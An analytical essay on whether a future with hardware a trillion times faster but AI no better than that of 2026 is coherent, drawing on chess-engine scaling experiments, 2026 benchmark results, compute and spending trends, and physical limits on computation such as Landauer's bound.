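# Today's AI on far-future computers: a coherent scenario or an anachronism?

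## What the scenario says and three ways to read it

Some pictures of the future combine computers vastly more powerful than today's with artificial intelligence (AI) no more capable than today's. For example, a society might have computers a trillion times faster than those of 2026. They would finish a calculation that now takes a year in about thirty microseconds, yet the society's AI would write, plan and prove theorems no better than present systems do. The objection to such pictures is that they are anachronistic, because they put the AI of one period on the hardware of another.

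Science fiction has many starships with enormous computers that answer the crew's questions and do little else. Forecasts can also combine powerful computers with limited AI. The economist Robin Hanson has described an economy of brain emulations, computer simulations of scanned human brains, that arrives while other AI is still weak. Thought experiments usually just assume the fast computers. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), imagines a "Compute Fairy" who made computers a trillion times faster in 2016, and asks what would happen over the next five years. In Kokotajlo's answer, the AI boom still happens, on a far larger scale, so AI does not stay at its 2016 level.

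### Terms

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic, such as one addition or multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so the fairy's gift is 12 OOMs. Kokotajlo puts the making of GPT-3, a language model from the AI company OpenAI, at 10²³ FLOP; after the gift, OpenAI makes something with 10³⁵ FLOP instead. LessWrong's *Compute*, a reference page on a discussion forum, also includes memory, storage and networking in the term. Memory matters for the scenario because a faster processor with no extra memory could run an existing model sooner but could not hold a much larger one. The discussion below assumes that memory grows along with speed.

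Training compute is the computation used to produce a model, and inference compute is the computation used to run it afterwards. A chess program, for example, uses more inference compute when it looks further ahead before a move.

Narrow AI performs well on a limited range of tasks and cannot carry that ability over to most others. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* notes that people found the match significant partly because they associated chess with general intelligence, which Deep Blue lacked. General AI has many definitions. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds reasoning tests for AI, gives a strict one in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defining it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

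Better methods, which researchers call algorithmic progress, can substitute for faster machines. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* cites a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

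AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. Many copies of the first such system would then be running almost at once. If the software came first instead, powerful AI would start out expensive and rare. People use the term so loosely that Stein-Perlman's *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023) advises defining it each time or avoiding it. The AI Impacts definition applies here.

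Chess also had an overhang. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) limited Stockfish 8, a modern chess program, to the computing power of a 1997 home computer. It still played at about 3,000 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Hippke estimated that it would have matched Kasparov on a desktop chip already on sale in 1994. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer in 1997 only because nobody had yet written a better program.

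### Three readings

"AI stays as it is" can mean that people keep the same program, that they learn no new methods, or that results do not improve.

| Reading | What stays fixed | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen program | The finished AI system | The speed of the machine that runs it |
| Frozen methods | The stock of known algorithms | The compute for training and running new systems |
| Frozen capability | What AI can do | Hardware and methods alike |

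A chess program from the 1990s fares quite differently in each row.

A frozen program is an old engine copied unchanged to a faster machine. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tried this with Rebel 6, a member of a family of engines that had won a world computer championship in 1992. It played 1,000 games against a current Stockfish and lost every one. These losses cannot show how much the new machine helped, because Rebel 6 was rated 2,415 on its original hardware against 3,544 for Stockfish 13, and a gap that size predicts one draw in about 2,200 games.

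Hippke got a usable number by comparing two engines closer in age. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times the compute to play level with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors had become only about eight times faster over those years, so buying a new computer would not have closed the gap. But a factor of 32 is only one and a half OOMs. With twelve OOMs more compute, Stockfish 3 would very probably outplay Stockfish 13 on present hardware, though it would still play only chess. Hippke tested only fast games, however, and nobody has measured an extrapolation this long.

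If methods are frozen, the programmers can start again, but only with what their colleagues knew in the 1990s. That already included neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by hand, but programmers lacked the compute to make much of them. In *The future of computer chess*, a thread on a forum for chess programmers, Blass quotes another member, mclane, who says that powerful enough graphics chips allowed neural networks to replace the hand-tuned rules engines had used to judge positions. This is one enthusiast's account, but if it is roughly right, a trillionfold gain in compute would have given the programmers of the 1990s a different kind of engine, based on a method that isn't limited to chess.

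Some crude methods would need more compute than any plausible hardware could provide. *Moore's Law*, a page of extracts from the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of the board game Go. A programmer with no insight could play it perfectly by searching every possible continuation, but the search would need vastly more compute than exists in the world, and twelve OOMs would not be nearly enough.

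If capability is frozen, the best chess program stays at Rebel's old strength, however fast computers become and whatever anyone invents. Faster computers produce each move in less time, but the moves are no better. Hippke's matches suggest this wouldn't happen by itself, since an unchanged engine plays better with more compute. Something would have to hold the level down, perhaps a rule against stronger programs or a limit on how well anyone can play.

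### Three things "anachronism" can mean

If "anachronism" means that the scenario contradicts itself, the charge fails against the frozen-program reading. It would hold only if faster computers necessarily brought better AI with them. Hippke ran an old engine on a new computer, and it is logically possible for people in the year 3000 to run a model from 2026. The AI Impacts definition of an overhang also assumes that hardware can exist before the software that would make full use of it. The charge is more plausible against a version of the scenario in which people freely use the new hardware to train new systems and yet get nothing better, because the outcome then depends on what more training does.

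A more modest objection is that the combination is possible but unlikely. Many histories might lead to computers a trillion times faster than ours, and perhaps AI stays at today's level in very few of them. Answering this objection requires evidence about who builds such hardware and why, and about how often computing power has grown without better software following. A single consistent story isn't enough, because it shows only that the combination is possible.

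The combination might also occur but not last. In Kokotajlo's thought experiment, the world has far-future computers and the AI of 2016 on the day of the fairy's visit, and the question is how the next five years change that mismatch. The dispute is then about whether the mismatch lasts long enough to belong in a picture of the far future. Five centuries would be enough, but five years hardly would. This objection applies most strongly to frozen capability, which requires every developer to fail or abstain for as long as the picture is meant to hold.

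### What "current-level" means in December 2026

The meaning of "current-level AI" depends on when the phrase was written. In 2010 it meant chess engines and spam filters. The LessWrong entry on computing overhang, written mostly in October 2012, describes large AI projects using a supercomputer's full capacity to search chess moves more deeply, or to run many operations at once on a huge database, as IBM's Watson did to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. A writer of that time who put the AI of the day on far-future computers was imagining a superb chess player or quiz contestant.

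In December 2026, "today's AI" means general-purpose models that work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, and that prove open mathematical conjectures. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how long waves can stay sharply focused. Yang (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* for the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that the proof covers every dimension, whereas mathematicians had proved the conjecture only in two, and that it settles two other central conjectures of analysis. The models produced the proof on 18 October, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed a day later. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had posed to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another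 27%. The average result took about three hours of the compute that an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscriber uses, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000.

Mathematics might be just another specialty for AI, as chess was. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of breadth because its small game-like environments come without instructions, and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, people had solved all 135 environments and every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 showed narrow ability, scoring 97.1% on a familiar environment with the help of software that people had tailored to it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

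Part of the early gap came from the scoring, which squares the ratio of a person's actions to the model's, so a model that needs ten times as many actions as a person gets 1% rather than 10%. But scores then rose steeply. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) gives 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and ARC Prize reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, both released in November.

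All of these figures come from ARC Prize's standard set-up. With software that carries the model's reasoning over from one move to the next, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. Changing the surrounding software raised the unchanged model's score by thirty points, so anyone who describes a frozen program has to state whether that software is frozen too. Raising the reasoning effort from medium to the maximum also increased GPT-6 Astra's standard score from 38.6% to 62.7%, and the whole test cost less because the model needed fewer moves.

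The same models do many kinds of paid work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on spreadsheets, legal assignments, science and code. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the model also broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network in all twelve attempts. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted.

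"Narrow" therefore no longer describes the best systems. They may still fall short of ARC Prize's strict definition of general AI, and Faisal reports that the foundation is preparing another test, which will focus on creating new ideas. But the best systems can clearly apply their abilities across fields, which narrow AI by definition cannot do. A writer who wants narrow AI on far-future computers would need to specify an older level of AI, such as that of 2010, or drop the word "narrow".

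The choice of year changes the scenario a great deal. A trillionfold speed-up of the AI of 2010 yields very fast chess engines and spam filters. With the AI of December 2026, the three hours of compute that Leech and colleagues report for an open problem would shrink to about ten billionths of a second, if every part of the calculation sped up equally. The scenario also assumes that the AI itself does not improve, but the AI of December 2026 already does some of the work of AI research.

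## The argument that the combination is an anachronism

Forecasters and forum commenters have argued for parts of the case that today's AI would be out of place on far-future hardware, usually while discussing how soon powerful AI would arrive. This section reconstructs the argument from those sources, because no single text makes the whole case.

1. Hardware improves gradually, so there will be years in which people hold ever more of it.
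2. Some of those people will spend it on AI.
3. Known methods, given more compute, yield more capable AI.
4. Far-future hardware exceeds the compute at which AI stops being narrow.

Therefore AI will not stay at today's level while hardware races ahead.

Computers will become ten times faster than today's, and later a thousand times faster, long before they become a trillion times faster. At each stage, some developers will use the faster machines to train larger and better AI systems. The AI of 2026 will therefore be long out of date by the time the far-future computer exists. This argument doesn't require any new discoveries about AI, though they would strengthen it.

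The premise about narrow AI matters most for older versions of the scenario. A writer in 2010 could have agreed that compute improves AI but replied that chess engines would just play better chess. Answering that objection requires the premise that AI stops being narrow with enough compute. The best systems of December 2026 are no longer narrow, so any clear improvement on them takes AI above today's level, and the first three premises are enough.

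### What else the same computer could do

A reviewer on LessWrong stated the general principle behind this argument in a comment on Kokotajlo's post about the Compute Fairy. Forecasters often pick a hypothetical AI technology and ask how much compute it would require. The reviewer thinks they should also ask what other kinds of AI that much compute could support. Otherwise they are assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the imagined technology is a reasonable use of the compute. There may be an easier way to do the same job, or a better version that needs no more compute.

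By Kokotajlo's figures, simulating a human brain with a detailed model of each neuron would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or roughly 10²⁵ FLOP for a simulated year. A novelist might use these figures only to decide how powerful a computer a story about a simulated brain needs. But 10²⁵ FLOP would also be enough to train GPT-3 about a hundred times, or to train one much larger language model. If the story has the simulated brain but no language models, readers can fairly ask why nobody used the computer to train one.

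The same principle applies outside computing. Suppose a story is set in a country with cheap fusion power where nearly every household still burns coal for heat. The author may have added fusion only to drive the spaceships, and carefully worked out how much power a spaceship needs. But cheap power would also run electric heaters, which would save people from mining coal and carting it to every house. The coal fires are physically possible, but they will look to readers like an oversight unless the story explains them, for example with power lines that don't reach the villages or a law that protects the miners.

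This comparison makes the argument about AI look a little stronger than it is. Everybody knows how to turn electricity into heat, but turning compute into more capable AI takes a method that keeps working at larger scale. The reviewer similarly complained that Kokotajlo's descriptions of the systems people might build after the fairy's visit specified enormous amounts of compute but left readers to imagine the impressive results. Kokotajlo agreed that there was a lot more to say about results, and attributed the omission mainly to lack of space and time, and partly to unease about publishing designs for powerful AI. Asking what else people could build with the compute is therefore only a start, and the answer depends on whether the premises are true.

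### How well the premises hold up

Hardware has improved gradually and with increasing effort. A guest on the Dwarkesh Podcast cites a study of a period in which the computing speed that a dollar buys rose a millionfold, while the investment and labour needed to sustain the improvement rose 18-fold. If a second millionfold gain raised the effort by the same factor, the effort needed would reach 324 times its original level by the time the total gain was a trillionfold. The guest adds that if AIs did the research, faster computers would enlarge the research workforce. A society whose AI stays weak would lack this extra workforce, so it would probably find far-future hardware harder to reach.

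If hardware stopped improving entirely, the first premise would be false, but the scenario would still fail because nobody would have the far-future computers. A better objection is that the hardware could arrive all at once, as it does from the Compute Fairy, so that people would not have spent years working with ever larger machines beforehand. But they would still have time to work with the computers after receiving them.

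Money is an obvious motive for spending the hardware on AI. *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, an online discussion between two writers on the future of AI, lists markets for more capable systems. Driving and warehouse logistics are each worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and software is worth close to half a trillion. Restaurants, grocery stores and hotels together come to around a trillion, including hundreds of billions for tasks such as taking orders and tracking stock.

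The second premise could also hold without much enthusiasm for AI. If hardware grew a trillionfold and AI developers received only a millionth of their present share, they would still have a million times their current compute. The main threat to this premise is a rule or agreement that makes practically every developer hold back. Kokotajlo tells readers to ignore the possibility that so much extra compute would make people take AI safety more seriously. That is reasonable in a thought experiment about what compute can do, but a forecast has to allow for that possibility.

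The third premise, that known methods yield more capable AI when they get more compute, is the most open to dispute. Recent history seems to favour it. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, the best language models of 2019 were barely coherent, while those of early 2023 answered fluently and had more general knowledge than any living person. The 2023 models did little better than guessing on science questions that need a lot of reasoning, but later models outscored experts with doctorates. Developers used far more compute over these years, but they also changed their methods, so the record can't show how much of the gain came from compute alone.

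The strongest reason to doubt the scenario is that AI may need a better way of learning, which faster computers do not supply. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a blog post, contrasts a teenager, who learns to drive in less than 100 hours, with Waymo's driverless cars, which had logged millions of hours and were still working up to highways and snow. The post also concludes that current AI designs are very crude, because the human brain's design reflects, at a guess, hundreds of millions of separate improvements, and language models probably contain far fewer.

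Slow learning alone does not refute the premise. A learner that needs ten thousand times as many examples may still learn the skill if it has the examples and the compute to process them. But a faster computer doesn't provide more real driving to learn from. It can simulate driving, but the learner's skill then depends on how closely the simulation matches real roads. This matters less in mathematics and games, where a computer can generate new problems and check the answers itself. I expect the premise to hold well where computers can generate the practice material, and less well where learning depends on slow events in the world.

 

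*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios for policymakers from the European think tank CFG, includes one called "Plateau", in which AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. Today's broader systems could also hit a limit. If AI stalled because developers ran out of affordable compute, a computer a trillion times faster would end the stall. The limit could persist alongside far-future hardware only if it had another cause, such as a shortage of ideas or of things to learn from.

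The fourth premise concerns how much compute is enough. Kokotajlo thinks some amount would obviously be enough, since developers could always search through possible designs until they found one that worked. He sees the real dispute as whether 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that it could well take more. He argued that engineers do not usually make things much better than evolution does, that evolution produced the brain through an enormous amount of trial and error, and that matching the brain with current technology might take more than 12 extra orders of magnitude of compute.

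Shah and Kokotajlo were debating 2020 methods and AI that would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Getting beyond narrow AI is less demanding, and developers have since done it on existing hardware. Shah's objection still applies to anyone who holds methods fixed at an early date, because 2010 methods might need far more compute than 2026 methods to reach the same breadth.

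### Scarce AI tends to come early

In *What To Do*, a 2011 LessWrong thread about a blog post by the mathematician John Baez, commenters disagreed over whether an AI that improved its own software could become very powerful within weeks. One thought the mathematics of hard problems would prevent this. For example, computer scientists suspect that no method can always find the exact shortest route through a set of cities quickly. If every added city doubles the work, a trillion times more compute allows only about forty more cities.

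Another commenter accepted that some problems are like this but saw no reason to expect that most are, least of all the skills at which people still far outperformed computers. AI research was then about half a million hours old, and computer components could run a million times faster than human thought. With plenty of fast hardware, an AI that understood AI research might therefore match all of the field's progress to date within hours or weeks.

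As an exception, this commenter allowed that a humanlike AI might be so bloated that it needed massive server farms and could not improve so fast. This seemed unlikely to last, because programmers could make the software more efficient and much better hardware would soon follow. When someone objected that nobody could have experience of such a future, the commenter replied that the experience was of people working out consistent scenarios. To keep AI scarce in a scenario, its author usually had human-level AI arrive early, "before hardware can advance much further".

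This is weak evidence because it is one person's impression of what other people had imagined, with no count of the scenarios. But the reasoning behind it is easy to check. If one copy of a program fills a server farm today, a farm with a trillion times the computing power could run a trillion copies. An author who wants AI to be rare and expensive therefore has to place it at a time when hardware is still limited.

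The exchange was about AI that is already as capable as people, so it cannot show that weak AI would never persist on fast computers. But it does suggest that a writer who wants AI to play only a small part in a story could make the hardware modest and capable AI too expensive for most people. That scenario is more coherent than one with weak AI and limitless hardware.

### Which readings the premises rule out

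If known methods improve with compute, a lack of new algorithms would not stop AI from improving. Premise 3 is therefore enough to reject the frozen-methods reading for the AI of 2026. Rejecting it for the narrow AI of 2010 also requires premise 4.

A defender of the frozen-capability reading can reject premise 2 by saying that nobody uses the hardware for AI, or premise 3 by saying that people do use it but gain nothing. Gradual hardware improvement alone doesn't rule out either possibility, but it makes both harder to believe, because people would have to keep ignoring better machines, or keep failing to benefit from them, for decades.

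The frozen-program reading remains coherent even if all four premises are true, because people can still run an old program on a new computer. If the new chips work differently, software can imitate the old machine step by step. Even if this imitation wasted 999 of every 1,000 operations, a computer a trillion times faster than today's would still run the program a billion times faster. The premises concern the systems that people go on to build, and building a better system does not delete the old one. An enthusiast in the far future could run a model from 2026 while everyone else used something better. The scenario becomes an anachronism only if the writer adds that the old model is still the best AI anyone has, which is a claim about frozen capability.

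## How far hardware can go and who pays for it

The argument's first premise is that hardware will keep improving, and the evidence for it mixes two kinds of growth, chips that do more work for the same money and customers buying more chips. A trillionfold gain from better chips could put a far-future computer on every desk, but getting that gain by buying more of the same chips would cost about a trillion times as much, and the money would run out long before then.

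### Better chips and bigger budgets

*Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026 by the research institute Epoch AI, shows that the computing performance a dollar of AI chips buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023 (with a range of 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as customers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports slower growth since the early 2010s, with performance per dollar doubling about every 2.5 years.

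Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the computation leading chips perform per joule doubles about every two years.

Some of these gains are hard to repeat. AI developers found that their models work well with less precise numbers, so chip designers moved from 32-bit formats to 8 or even 4 bits. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so going from 32 bits to 4 makes it about eight times faster. There is little or no room for further cuts. Epoch AI found that raw operations per second on graphics chips grew by only about 20% a year, and that the rest of the gains came from lower precision and circuits specialised for AI.

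In an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum written when GPT-4 was new, Brian based a sceptical forecast on gains of this sort. Running AI through general-purpose software is like using a nuclear power station to light a giant flashlight to shine on solar panels. Removing the flashlight saves a great deal of energy, but it can be done only once. Brian expected the methods behind AI progress to stagnate within ten years, and put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 5%. Both chips and AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the forecast looks poor. But each source of gains can still be used only once, and anyone who extends the trend for decades is assuming that engineers will keep finding new ones.

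Spending on AI chips has grown much faster than the chips have improved. In constant 2025 dollars, Epoch AI's sales figures add up to less than $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Spending rose about sixteenfold over that period while performance per dollar rose about two and a half times, so by the end of it customers were buying about forty times as much computing power per quarter.

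Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that led sales in 2023 and 2024. That total had tripled in a year. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with sixfold in 2023.

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown faster still, by about five times a year since 2020. Among leading models since 2018, the growth was slightly slower, at 4.2 times a year. Epoch AI attributes this to faster chips (a factor of about 1.4 a year), larger numbers of chips (1.7) and longer training runs (1.5). These factors do not multiply to exactly 4.2 because the records for some models are incomplete. Training runs cannot lengthen much further, because according to Epoch AI, runs of more than about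 nine months make little economic sense, and leading developers will reach that length around 2027.

### The arithmetic of a trillionfold gain

A trillionfold gain takes about forty doublings, since 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion. How long that takes depends heavily on which trend continues.

| Trend that continues | Growth | Years to a trillionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Raw operations per second on a graphics chip | 20% a year | about 150 |
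| Performance per dollar since the early 2010s | doubles every 2.5 years | 100 |
| Energy efficiency | doubles every 2 years | 80 |
| Performance per dollar since 2023 | 49% a year | about 70 |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | 2.5 times a year | 30 |
| Training compute since 2018, rounded | 4 times a year | 20 |

The two fastest trends would bring far-future hardware within a working lifetime, but they depend on spending that cannot keep rising. If training compute grew fourfold every year for twenty years while performance per dollar rose by 49% a year, better chips would account for a factor of about 2,900. Nearly all of the remaining factor of close to 400 million would have to come from spending, which would have to grow about 2.7-fold every year.

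Epoch AI puts worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. If that spending grew 2.7 times a year and the economy stayed the same size, it would equal world output in less than five years. Epoch AI concludes that once the leading developers are using most of the world's AI chips, fourfold growth can continue only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. AI that never improved on today's would be much less likely to do that. A world with frozen AI would therefore probably have to rely on better chips to reach far-future hardware, and that would take 70 to 100 years even if the trends held throughout.

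### What physics allows

A computer a trillion times faster would have to get nearly all of its gain from doing more operations at once, because the speed of light limits how quickly it can do them one after another. The H100 completes 1.83 billion clock cycles a second, and light travels 16 centimetres during each one. If the cycles were a trillion times shorter, light would cover about a thousandth of the width of an atom in each. Doing more operations at once helps only with calculations that can be divided into parts.

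For decades, the main way to fit more operations on a chip was to shrink the transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an industry roadmap in which the distance between neighbouring transistor gates falls from 48 nanometres to only 38 by 2037. If both dimensions shrank in proportion, about 1.6 times as many transistors would fit in the same area. The smallest spacing the paper considers is 2.5 nanometres, only a few times the repeating distance in a silicon crystal. That would allow about 370 times as many. Engineers can also stack transistors in layers, but each layer gives off heat that must be removed. The energy each operation uses therefore matters more in the end than the space it takes up.

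Nearly all present chips use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) technology, which stores bits as electric charge. When a transistor switches or a wire changes its voltage, most of the stored energy turns into heat. Ho and colleagues estimated the minimum energy a CMOS chip could use for one operation. They multiplied the energy of a single switch by the number of switches in an operation, made a similar calculation for the wires, and added the two. Many of the inputs are uncertain (a 4-bit operation might need anywhere from 30 to 3,000 switches), so they repeated the calculation many times, drawing a random value for each input from a range.

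The central estimate is that CMOS chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100. This is uncertain by roughly a factor of five either way, so a gain of 40 times or 1,000 times is also plausible. At the recent rate of 40% a year, a 200-fold gain would take about sixteen years from the H100's release in 2022, so conventional chips would reach it around 2038. They would still be far short of a trillionfold gain in efficiency.

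A different kind of chip could go further, up to a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing a bit forces something that could have been in either of two states into a single state. The lost information must end up as disorder, or heat, in the surroundings. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, 300 kelvin, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physicists have tested the principle in the laboratory, and *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (2026) cites one experiment from 2012 and a high-precision one from 2014.

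In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use Landauer's bound to calculate a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ 8-bit operations per joule, assuming that each operation erases about ten bits. Chips in early 2025 managed about 10¹³, which leaves room for roughly a three-million-fold improvement. This total includes the 200-fold gain for conventional chips. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on low-energy circuit design, likewise puts the energy of a CMOS switch about six orders of magnitude above Landauer's bound.

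An estimate of a three-million-fold gain is probably too high. Ho and colleagues note that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the minimum energy, because thermal noise would otherwise flip it too often. Cooling the computer lowers that minimum, but on Earth an ideal refrigerator would use as much energy as the cooling saved, and a real one would use more. A machine that erases bits as present computers do, and draws the same power, therefore falls short of a trillionfold gain by a factor of at least 300,000.

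Reversible computing could get around the bound by not erasing anything. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and returns one, so a result of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. The computer can then run the steps backwards to clear its working memory and recover much of the energy. But it needs more storage and more steps, and its circuits usually have to switch slowly, because charging a wire gradually wastes less energy.

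Existing devices are far from the theoretical ideal. Loss (2026), in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, notes that CMOS circuits that recover part of their energy still move thousands of kT at each logic element. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a superconducting adder from 2019 that lost only 24 kT per junction. Size is another difficulty. *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for a very large AI processor, rejects one company's reversible design because its resonator can be 34 micrometres across. At the H100's density, about 90,000 transistors would fit in that area.

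Loss proposes using the spins of single electrons instead, at 4 kelvin. Loss calculates that a logic gate could then use five to seven orders of magnitude less energy than its CMOS equivalent, and less than erasing one bit requires. At that temperature even an ideal refrigerator uses about 74 joules to remove each joule of heat, so cooling would cancel nearly two orders of magnitude of the saving. A desktop computer a trillion times more powerful than today's would depend on reversible computing, but nobody knows how much that technique can achieve in practice.

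Larger energy supplies would increase total AI compute even if chips didn't improve. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, a share that could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these increases would let AI use 300,000 times as much energy. Collecting the Sun's whole output in space would multiply that by another billion. The table multiplies these figures by the limits on chips to give total AI compute as a multiple of its level in early 2025.

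| Chips | Present energy use | Solar power on Earth | All the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present chips | 1 | 300,000 | 300 trillion |
| CMOS at its estimated limit | 200 | 60 million | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Landauer's bound, no reversible computing | 3 million | 900 billion | 9 × 10²⁰ |

A society confined to Earth would therefore need both chips near Landauer's bound and planetary-scale solar power to get close to a trillion times today's total computing power. With conventional chips, it would have to collect energy in space. A writer who gives ordinary households computers a trillion times as powerful as today's is assuming a breakthrough in reversible computing, or at least that each household can use an enormous machine elsewhere.

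### If AI stopped improving, who would buy the chips?

Physical limits leave room for a great deal of progress, but that progress needs funding. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) attributes about three quarters of the planned 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips, as well as smartphone chips. AI companies compete with other customers for memory too, and in 2025 their demand raised memory prices for makers of phones, cars and games consoles.

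Much of this spending is a bet on better AI. Epoch AI argues that investors will prefer to scale up in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns before paying for the next stage. If one stage produced AI no better than the last, they would have less reason to fund another. Chip companies would then sell less and have less to spend on new designs and factories. So even without a law against better chips, a world whose AI stayed at today's level might never build far-future computers, which would make the scenario incoherent.

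The finances already look stretched. Epoch AI found that capital spending at the same five companies was growing by about 70% a year, while cash from their operations was growing by about 23%. If those trends continued, spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026, and the companies would have to use savings, borrow or issue shares to keep expanding. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon had $1.2 billion in cash left over twelve months after capital spending, down from about $26 billion a year earlier. The companies were still profitable, but the expansion could stop quickly if investors no longer believed that AI would improve.

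Past gains in computing are a good reason to doubt that hardware needs AI money to improve. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which the energy efficiency of computers doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. At those rates, efficiency doubled 36 times by 2000, a gain of about 70 billion times, and by 2012 the total gain was more than a trillion times. Almost all of this happened before AI was an important market for chips. Governments, scientists and businesses paid for it, and later people who bought home computers, games and phones did too.

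AI got its first specialised hardware from one of those markets, video games, whose players helped pay for graphics chips long before AI companies bought them in bulk. Brian describes how these chips, designed to draw detailed graphics, turned out to suit machine learning because both tasks involve many similar calculations at once. Nvidia released CUDA, a tool for programming the chips directly, in 2007, but its machine learning library came only in 2014, and Google announced its own AI chips in 2016.

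The same customers might not be able to pay for a second trillionfold gain. The first began with vacuum-tube machines, which were far from the limits of physics, and each further gain has taken more research effort. However, the AI boom doesn't seem to have sped up chip design much. Sales of AI chips rose sixteenfold in under three years, yet the doubling time for performance per dollar only shortened from about 2.5 years to 1.7. Epoch AI measured the two periods differently, and the full effect may not be visible yet because new designs take years to reach the market. Still, these figures suggest that losing the AI money would slow chip improvement much less than chip purchases.

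AI that stopped improving would also still have customers. Brian, who was sceptical about further progress, wrote that wide use of the models of the time would be an economic revolution even if they never got better. The models of 2026 can do far more. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, with especially strong demand for coding and agents. Some customers were paying for recent improvements, so the figure overstates how fast demand for unchanged AI would grow. But the five best-equipped AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably ran recommendation systems, image generators and less advanced language models, whose owners would still want cheaper chips.

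Lower running costs could bring in many more users. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on various tests fell five- to tenfold a year, thanks to competition, better software and better chips. But the software gains can also hurt chipmakers, because customers need fewer chips if usage grows more slowly than efficiency. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

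Demand for today's AI would also probably level off long before a trillionfold gain. Epoch AI estimates that current construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, or more than about 160 million. If everyone on Earth eventually had a thousand agents, the total would be about eight trillion, some 50,000 times as many. That increase would account for fewer than five of the twelve orders of magnitude in a trillionfold gain. It is hard to see who would pay for the other seven just to run today's AI.

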